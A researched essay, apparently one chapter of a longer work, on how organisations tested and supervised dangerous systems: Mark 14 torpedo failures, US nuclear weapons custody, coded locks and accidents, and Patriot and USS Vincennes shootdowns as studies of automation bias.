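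### What kept the evidence out

The Newport station that tested the Mark 14 torpedo was also responsible for the instrument that measured its depth. Lockwood's net worked because it did not depend on that instrument. Butt's photographs were similarly independent of the crews' judgement. But independent testing was not enough for the British army. The general who directed the 1928 exercises designed them to show the armoured force's limitations, and the enthusiasts still decided what the results meant. The army changed its methods only after defeats in the desert.

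Secrecy made testing even harder. The bureau hid the magnetic exploder from the fleet by issuing torpedoes with a dummy version, the Mark 5, and even some of the people working on the real one knew only vaguely what it was for. In 1939 Newport reported unexplained premature explosions. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and warned that the engineers were not testing the device properly, but the bureau's corrective orders achieved little. William Blandy, the bureau's chief, relaxed the secrecy rules in 1941, too late for the fleet to try the exploder before the war. Britain, Germany and Italy had their own magnetic exploders by then, so the secrecy protected little. If crews had received the real device earlier, they could have tested it with every practice shot under a friendly ship.

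Torpedoes were also expensive. The destroyers' version, the Mark 15, cost $10,000, and the navy wanted its practice torpedoes back. It tested the magnetic exploder live only in 1926, against an old submarine. *Torpedoes* reports that the first shot sank it, but Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two shots, one of which passed under the hull without exploding. At the Mark 15's price, a dozen more live shots would have cost $120,000, while the 800 or so torpedoes that the Pacific Fleet's submarines fired before Lockwood's net tests would have cost about $8 million.

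An attack at sea tested the crew and the torpedo together, so when an attack failed it was easy to blame the captain. The tests with nets, a cliff and dropped warheads did not depend on the captain's aim. Bomber Command made the opposite mistake and trusted its crews too readily. A crew who saw fires through cloud might honestly believe they were over the target. Both organisations needed a way to separate what the operator thought had happened from what the equipment had done.

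Counting activity did not show whether a capability was working. Bomber Command could add up its flights and the bombs it dropped without learning where the bombs fell. According to Defense Media Network, American submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed 211 ships, but the total was later reduced to 109 using Japanese records. That is about 13 torpedoes for each ship instead of seven. The navy could have repaired the Mark 14 torpedo without knowing the correct total, but an accurate count might have made the need for repairs harder to dispute.

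In 1943 Blandy rebuked Newport and his own bureau for accepting the design without proper tests. He ordered that the navy adopt no torpedo device until it passed a test as close as possible to battle conditions. The destroyers off Coronado had produced good evidence five years earlier, but their commander had to leave the investigation to the bureau. Lockwood was an admiral with his own submarines and torpedoes, so he could repeat the test until the bureau had to accept the result.

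## Who may release a weapon that has hardly ever been used?

The US Navy could settle the argument over its torpedoes by firing a few at a net, but nobody could learn to command nuclear weapons that way. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and no country has used one in war since. Officials had to rely on exercises, accidents and argument to work out who could order their use and who could prevent it.

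Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, says a weapon should always work when called upon and never detonate through accident, breakdown, human error or malice. These two demands conflict. If a bomber crew needs a message from headquarters to arm a bomb, an enemy can prevent them from arming it by destroying headquarters. But a crew that can arm the bomb without a message might do so because it is mistaken, disloyal or mad.

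Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use and never to be used without that order. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, and in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) he describes two ways to handle it. Under assertive control, civilian leaders keep the weapons, or something needed to fire them, out of the hands of the armed forces, which favours "never". Under delegative control, officers hold working weapons and leaders trust them to follow orders, which favours "always". Feaver expects leaders to delegate more when a sudden attack could kill them or destroy the weapons, and less when they distrust their officers. American control began as assertive, became much more delegative in the 1950s and moved partly back in the 1960s.

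### Civilian custody

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of every American bomb to the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five civilians. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret account, President Truman was shocked to learn in April 1947 that the country had only about 13 bombs. Nobody had assembled any of them, and no competent team was available to do it.

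That November, General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the military's liaison committee with the commission, asked for the bombs, arguing that the armed forces could not be ready to use weapons they did not hold. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the forces could not rely on the weapons anyway, because they had no experience of handling, storing or maintaining them. Both men had a point, but the forces could hardly gain that experience without the bombs.

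The two sides met in New Mexico in May 1948. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the military's atomic weapons organisation, said that the men who would use a bomb in battle must already have handled, assembled and repaired it. He also wanted a single chain of command from the president to the unit, since confusion under divided control might prevent a weapon from arriving. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, doubted that soldiers could learn to recognise when a bomb's design needed improving.

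Truman sided with the commission that July, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. By then American bombers were in Europe, but their bombs were in the United States. A policy paper in September left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president.

The forces gained their experience anyway, because by 1950 they were inspecting and maintaining the stockpile under the commission's supervision. One storage site had 11 commission staff and about 500 military personnel. Lilienthal's practical objection had largely disappeared, but his constitutional objection remained.

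### The military gets the bombs

Crews could store the casing and explosives of an early atomic bomb separately from its capsule of nuclear material, and the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without the capsule. After the Korean War began in June 1950, Truman let the military keep bombs without their capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. Fast aircraft would bring the capsules from the United States in an emergency.

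This compromise did not last. Truman had already decided to give the air force some capsules when he called in the commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, in April 1951, and the air force took them to Guam in June. Two years later Eisenhower let the military match capsules to casings at US-controlled storage sites on land and aboard ships.

A practice alert in June 1955 revealed serious delays in transferring the remaining weapons. Eisenhower approved a quicker method in April 1956. If one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency, the commission's custodians would hand over every finished weapon without waiting for the president's approval. A revision in 1960 took this power from individual commanders and gave it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

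The Atomic Energy Commission kept custody of weapons above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, for the longest. From 1956, though, a naval officer could act as its custodian aboard a warship. In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred the last of the weapons stationed with the forces to the Department of Defense, leaving the commission with only a reserve. The department lists 13 American nuclear weapons in 1947 and 12,305 in 1959. A few civilian custodians could watch over 13 weapons, but hardly over thousands if crews had to be able to use them at a few minutes' notice.

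### Permission in advance

Eisenhower also gave commanders some permission in advance to fire the weapons they held, first for defending American territory against bombers. In May 1957 he signed a broader authorisation for emergencies in which commanders could not reach him. Officials then spent more than two years working out the detailed instructions.

These instructions remained secret for four decades. Burr (2001) published them in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* for the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that presses for the release of government documents. If there was no time or no means to consult the president, a commander could use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack on the United States or a major attack on large American forces abroad or at sea. His authority lasted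 only until he could reach the president or a successor. A draft of the 1957 order, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), limited him to the necessary weapons and military targets and told him to report at once. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also required him to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

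Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions. He said in June 1958 that letting a local commander decide would be "getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven senior officers to read them. According to the National Security Archive, he was particularly concerned that these officers not pass their authority down to others, such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval.

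One large gap in the instructions was that they did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks on American forces overseas from conventional ones. Burr points out that if Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. This was consistent with NATO's plans at the time, but it let a general make perhaps the most important decision of a war.

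Keeping advance authority secret could also weaken its deterrent effect, because it discourages an enemy from trying to kill the president only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, however, expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which he feared might then try to restrict American weapons on their soil.

### One sentry and a telephone line

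American law forbade giving an atomic weapon to a foreign government, but NATO's plans relied on allied aircraft and missiles to deliver American warheads. Officials got round the ban by promising that the warheads would stay in American "custody", a word that did not appear in the Atomic Energy Act. They took it to mean that nobody could get at a weapon without authorisation except by force, though they did not specify how much.

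In 1958, officials assured Congress that the nuclear parts of weapons would stay separate from allied aircraft and missiles. In January 1960, NATO's supreme commander, an American general, decided to keep some allied aircraft ready to take off within fifteen minutes with complete nuclear weapons aboard, and the practice began that July. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, had to find this out for itself.

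Some of its members toured the European bases late that year with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, relates what Agnew remembered. At one airfield, he found a young American soldier guarding nuclear bombs on West German fighter-bombers. Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilots ran to their aircraft and nobody had told him it was all right. The sentry wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs.

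Agnew told the story many years later and may have embellished it, but the committee's own records describe the same problem. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that American control had been "just a token custody". Members feared a coup by local officers, and had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO headquarters in Paris. A sentry there might have had no quick way to check whether an order was genuine.

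Some missiles had a better arrangement, at least on paper. Launching a Jupiter missile took two keys, one held by an American and the other by an allied officer. The Department of Defense history concedes that American custody then depended on one key. In a report that reached the new president, John F. Kennedy, early in 1961, the committee accused the Pentagon of ignoring the intent of the law. It also recommended a lock, suggested by Agnew, that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered a code.

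### Coded locks

In the late 1950s the military began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the nuclear material built in. These were quicker to use, but a custodian could no longer make a bomb harmless by keeping its capsule of nuclear material in a safe. The lock restored this control by letting him withhold the code instead.

Kennedy doubted whether the arrangements in Europe were legal, and according to the National Security Archive he stopped sending weapons for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way. In a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the law on American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and keep a weapon useless after someone had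 seized it. He thought the available locks would probably stop a lone deranged person and would discourage unauthorised use by troops. They could not guarantee that a seized weapon would stay useless unless it destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

The cheapest option cost about $3 million and covered only Jupiter missiles and the allied aircraft on alert. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the most expensive, which cost about $23 million and would take until August 1964 to complete. It covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those of American forces. Most weapons would get an electromechanical lock, but some bombs would get only a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, without which the bomb could not work.

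The lock's effect depended on who knew the number. If only a general in Paris knew it, a rogue unit could not fire, but neither could a loyal unit that had lost contact with him. If the American custodian on the base knew it, the weapon was as ready as before, but the lock gave no protection against the custodian. Wiesner presented this flexibility as an advantage because commanders could pass the number down as a crisis grew, but doing so could also make the lock's protection weakest when people were most frightened.

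General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, accepted locks where allied troops might get hold of a weapon, but at the 1962 hearing he objected to them on weapons that only Americans handled. He said that communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war, and that one explosion at a headquarters could leave American units with weapons they could not use. The committee largely agreed with him. It had proposed locks to protect against allies and saboteurs, saw no need for them on American ships, and complained that the administration was moving before it had any operational experience.

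Drills could have provided some of that experience, for example by showing how often a code failed to arrive. They could not show how often an American crew would try to fire without orders, or how many headquarters would survive the first hour of a war. Lemnitzer was weighing two unknown risks, and an officer whose job is to win a war will naturally worry more about a weapon that fails to fire than about one fired without orders. Putting locks on American weapons also implied that American officers might disobey, and few of them would have welcomed that suggestion.

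### Two people and eight zeros

The armed forces had fewer objections to the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, cited the rule in 1959 as one reason he thought an accidental detonation was extremely unlikely. The rule mainly reduces the risk that one person will act on impulse or make a mistake that nobody notices. It doesn't prevent misuse if both people agree to break the rules. Its drawback is that two qualified people must be present and awake at all times, and if one collapses, the other cannot lawfully carry on alone.

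Personnel screening is meant to keep unreliable people away from the weapons. By the time of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973), the Pentagon was reporting data on a "human reliability program", which checked people's records and health and removed those with problems such as heavy drinking. Screening makes each member of a pair more trustworthy, but every removal leaves a gap in a trained crew, and people who fear losing their jobs have a reason to hide their problems from a doctor. Screening also cannot predict how a healthy officer will behave during a war scare.

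Minuteman missiles, in silos in the United States, show how these safeguards can depend on each other. In August 1963, officials put off deciding whether to give the missiles coded locks until they had seen a feasibility study, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, later claimed that the missiles needed a code, but that until 1977 it was 00000000 and every crew knew it.

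The Air Force denied this, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 manual, the eight code switches normally stood at zero, and the launch checklist of the time has no step for changing them. According to the command's official history for 1977, the command had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and install new panels that would work only with a code sent from outside.

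The Air Force may have meant that the zeros were not strictly a code, since they kept nobody out. That would make its denial technically true, but Blair's main point would stand. The documents he quotes are good evidence that before 1977 a crew had everything it needed to unlock its missiles, so the lock would not have stopped the people most able to misuse them.

The change came from an effort to save money. Strategic Air Command wanted fewer crews, who would have to go on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. Blair says officers had already been napping for years, against the two-person rule, and the Air Force had tolerated it. With one officer officially allowed to sleep, the command needed another way to stop the other from launching alone, so the missiles finally got a real code.

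### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

Codes could not prevent a crash from detonating a weapon by accident. From the late 1950s, Strategic Air Command kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. The Joint Chiefs called the risk of accidental detonation negligible because four separate controls had to operate first. If each control failed in one accident out of a hundred, independently of the others, all four would fail together once in 100 million accidents, but a crash can trip several controls at the same time.

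On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) reports that one behaved as if the crew had armed and dropped it. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that as the aircraft came apart, cords attached to the bomb pulled out its safety pins, just as they would have in a real attack. Its parachute opened and the arming sequence began. A single switch was still set to "safe", and the bomb did not explode.

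The other bomb's parachute did not open. The impact turned the bomb's switch to "armed" but also broke the electrical contacts needed for detonation. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, as Connecticut Public (2013) reports. The original investigators had noted that the switch on the first bomb worked as designed. Jones complained that it had no backup, and switches of the same kind had failed in other incidents.

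Engineers had begun removing the cords before the accident. The investigators asked them to hurry, and the flights continued. Power had complained about the cords two years earlier, mainly because he wanted something more convenient for operations.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, in Spain, killing seven airmen. The ordinary explosives in some of its bombs went off and spread plutonium over the countryside, and another bomb fell into the sea. Lewis Strauss had warned in 1958, when he was head of the Atomic Energy Commission, that sealed-pit weapons could contaminate an area this way. In 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, in Greenland, and its four bombs broke up. The military then ended the alert flights. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that this was seven years after Goldsboro. By then the United States could answer a surprise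 attack with missiles from silos and submarines, so it gave up less by ending the flights than it would have in 1961.

Palomares and Thule also led to a new safety standard, which limited the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation anywhere in the arsenal to one in a million a year. But many older weapons stayed in service. In 1974 the Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy showed officials circuit boards burned in real incidents, to demonstrate that a fire might arm a bomb. Burr reports that military officials were hostile and thought there was "enough safety" already. Sandia later identified four weapon types that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted this in principle in 1979, but all four were still a concern when a Sandia engineer reviewed the programme in 1986.

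### Luck or good safeguards?

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, studied these accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argues that luck did more to prevent disaster than the armed forces admitted. In his view, complicated systems fail in ways their designers do not foresee, extra safeguards can create new dangers, and organisations that fear blame hide the evidence they need to learn from.

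Thule is his most striking example. The bomber was monitoring a radar station that would warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether there had been an attack or only a fault. But if one of the bomber's weapons had exploded in the crash, it could have destroyed both the station and the aircraft. Headquarters would have lost both at once, as it would in a Soviet attack, and could have mistaken the accident for one.

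Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that some organisations run dangerous equipment with remarkably few serious failures, through constant training, duplicate checks and a habit of reporting mistakes. Nobody has ever set off an American nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, and this was not all luck. By 1959 designers were aiming for bombs that would produce no nuclear explosion if their ordinary explosives went off at a single point. At Palomares the ordinary explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion. The bomb at Goldsboro had a single point of failure, but an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command says that today's Minuteman system has none.

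Sagan is more persuasive about learning than about luck. A physicist who surveyed weapon safety for Sandia in 1959 had trouble getting accident records from the armed services. He warned that an accident could turn the public against keeping weapons ready or be mistaken for the start of a war. His report therefore gave commanders reasons to care about safety even if they cared only about readiness. Two decades later, the Pentagon was still deciding what to do about four dangerous weapons. Engineers generally found the faults, but they could not take the bombers or bombs out of service themselves.

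The absence of a detonation is weak evidence about whether safety or luck prevented one. If the risk had been 3 per cent every year since 1945, there would still have been almost a one-in-ten chance of getting through eighty years without a detonation. Such a record could not come close to confirming a standard of one in a million, so engineers have to estimate the risk from tests and knowledge of how parts fail. When Sandia tried this in the mid-1970s, its staff found that for some kinds of accident they could not calculate how unsafe any of the weapons were.

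## What happens when a machine acts faster than its supervisor can judge?

Some air defence systems fire at anything their computers classify as a threat unless a person stops them. The US Army's Patriot can do this, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van with a crew of two. Computers classify each object on the radar and show the crew the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends aircraft a coded radio challenge called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it.

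### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In March 2003 a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles but could also defend themselves, so the rules let the crew fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. They fired, and the two airmen in the Tornado died.

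Patriot operators had some reason to doubt their screens. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a battery, recalled in *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) that the screens showed incoming missiles that did not exist and labelled friendly American aircraft as missiles.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could fire until someone set a launcher to ready, which gave officers time for a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this safeguard failed in April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available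 launcher fired at once.

The missile switched on its own seeker as it neared the target. There was no ballistic missile for it to find, and it hit a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was the third airman to die. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

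In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which responded by bombing the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to request approval, so the rule made Patriot nearly useless against the weapons it was there to stop. However, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

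### A good record and a bad ratio

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and almost certainly stopped them all. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

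Depending on this ratio, a crew could reasonably trust the same equipment in one war and not in another. Suppose the computers mistook only one flight in 20,000 for a missile. In 41,000 flights they would produce about two false targets. With nine real missiles, two of every eleven targets would be false, or 18 per cent, which was Patriot's actual rate in Iraq. In a mass attack with 500 missiles and 500 friendly flights, the same computers would have about a one-in-forty chance of producing even one false target.

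The Defense Science Board found that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so they had little outside information to check a track against. The Army ran Patriot largely automatically and trained operators to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

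### How the Army learned to trust it

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. By his account, the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

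That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army was very pleased with the results. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then cut crews' training and put less experienced soldiers in the van.

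Army investigators later criticised the training as "rote drills". Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Tests had shown that the computers sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training had not covered this. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft.

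Hawley also blames his own profession, which specializes in fitting equipment to its users. Its members had spent years assessing Patriot's controls and displays, often with questionnaires, but missed the larger change in the crew's job from operating a weapon to supervising one.

He is not a neutral witness, since the shootings proved him right, but the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions. The problem recurred in a 2006 test of new software. The Army had added a coordination centre, like the combat information center on Navy ships, so that two people in a van no longer had to manage alone. The test unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and it "shot down" friendly aircraft in much the same way as in 2003. In 2017 Hawley reported that such errors still occurred when tests went off script.

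### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the supervisor's difficulty twenty years before the war, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to the operator, so the operator gets the hardest cases. An operator who seldom does the work loses the skill for it, but needs more skill than before when the machine fails. Bainbridge also cited experiments by Norman Mackworth showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

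A more reliable machine is harder to supervise, because it gives the operator less practice and less reason to pay attention. After the shootings, Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence centre, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom were followed by one minute of panic. People who approve one harmless request after another from an AI agent may similarly lose attention.

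The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but that helps only if operators are good at supervising, and Hawley thinks people are very poor at it. He would still keep automation, because a crew approving every shot could not keep up with a mass missile attack. He wants longer training built around hard cases, so that crews learn from experience when to trust the system. That should help, but he has no evidence that even an expert could have recognised the Tornado in ten seconds.

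### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines a powerful radar with computers that track aircraft and guide missiles. In this case the crew made the mistake even though Aegis had the correct data.

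The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's tapes. An operator detected a military IFF code and announced an F-14 fighter. He had set his equipment to the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer jumped up and said the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the idea.

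Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew warned the aircraft repeatedly by radio and got no answer. As it came closer, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending and speeding up, but the tapes show it was climbing steadily. When the missiles left the ship, the aircraft was at 12,950 feet and 385 knots, but *Vincennes* later reported that it was at 7,800 feet and 445 knots, and descending.

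The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed on the reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. Rogers was watching the speedboats on a large screen that could not display altitude, so he depended on what people told him.

Two Navy medical officers suggested that the petty officer, already certain that he was tracking an attacker, had unconsciously made the data fit that belief. Samuel Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, gives a more mechanical explanation in *The Fog of War*. He writes that the airliner was first track 4474, but the computers renumbered it 4131 and gave the old number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner.

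The tapes give this some support. A minute or two before the launch, they show 4474 as an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed *Vincennes* reported for the airliner. But several operators remembered seeing the low altitude for the airliner's own track, which a mix-up over track numbers does not explain. Both causes may have contributed.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had already heard several other reasons to fire. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on data from his ship's computers.

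A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, was also tracking the airliner on radar. Its captain, David Carlson, saw a steady climb and no sign of a fighter's radar, and concluded it was an airliner. He assumed a ship with Aegis must have better information than he did, so he did not tell *Vincennes*.

### Why adding a person is not enough

People on *Vincennes* identified the aircraft, judged its intentions and pressed the button, and one more person listening to the same shouted reports would probably have agreed with them. Yet officials often answer worries about automated weapons by promising to keep a human in the loop. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has described it as automated with a "man-in-the-loop" override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

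Human approval may not have protected the Tornado either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the shot. According to Hawley, the batteries were in automatic mode when they hit the F/A-18. If both accounts are right, an operator approved the shot at the Tornado.

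The Patriot crews showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Warning them to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado, but the same advice could have made the *Vincennes* crew more willing to believe each other over their consoles. Telling crews to trust the computer more has the reverse problem. Crews need a way to tell when the machine is right, which they don't get from approving its decisions.

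A check also has to be independent of what it checks, as the Navy had found with the depth recorder for its torpedoes. Keeping Patriot's launchers on standby gave officers more time, but they were still looking at the same false track. Another radar that showed no missile would have been more useful. *Sides* could have provided an independent check for *Vincennes*, but Carlson kept his conclusion to himself.

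*The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading*, a 2026 opinion article in Military Times, argues that having a person whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure. This goes a little too far, because an approver with a separate source of information, enough time and only a few decisions to make could catch real errors. A Patriot crew facing a fast target in 2003 had none of these advantages.

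### How the Army and the Navy divided the work

Aegis and Patriot can do much the same things automatically. The table summarises the comparison by CSET.

| Task | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a contact | The crew, or stored rules that the crew can switch on one at a time | The crew, or automatic identification mode |
| Picking out threats for the crew to engage | "Auto SM" setting | Semi-automatic mode |
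| Firing unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" setting, for threats that meet set conditions | Automatic mode, for threats that meet set conditions |

The Navy calls the Aegis settings "doctrines", although they are stored instructions to a computer. One sends identification friend or foe (IFF) challenges to aircraft in a chosen area. Another assigns identities using location, speed, course and IFF, and a third clears the display of false tracks, such as those caused by weather.

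These settings let a captain make some decisions before a fight. Suppose he expects low-flying missiles from the north. He could allow automatic fire only at objects coming from that direction, below 1,000 feet and faster than 500 knots. Flight 655 came from the north but flew higher and slower than those limits, so the system would not have fired at it automatically. The captain can choose such limits calmly, hours in advance, and review them with his officers. But someone would still have to judge anything outside them on the spot, including an attack from high altitude or a doubtful contact like the airliner.

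Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence what the system did. Designers have to build such points into the system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract. Units can add limits later, as the Patriot batteries did with their launchers, but that example is not encouraging.

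The larger difference was in how the two services used the equipment. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a contact, even when the system is in an automatic mode. The Navy warned them in a 1991 training manual that IFF equipment might malfunction. CSET concludes that the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on the crew, and that neither approach is fail-safe.

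The contrast is useful but somewhat oversimplified. The Navy wrote that manual three years after *Vincennes*, so its caution may be a result of the disaster rather than a description of the habits that led to it. The missions also differ, because a ballistic missile often leaves no time for several people to discuss it. CSET is also wrong to say that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. Crowe pointed out in 1988 that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type. Aegis recorded the altitude, speed and IFF code correctly, and the crew had to interpret them.

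### Cadets and civilians

The accidents show that automation bias can kill, but not how common it is or whether training reduces it. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, who were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

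Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tails, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and made some of the advice wrong at random.

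In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In those rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

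Cadets and the public were about equally likely to reject correct advice, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. But the cadet figure is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 520 rounds with AI advice in total. They counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept his answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

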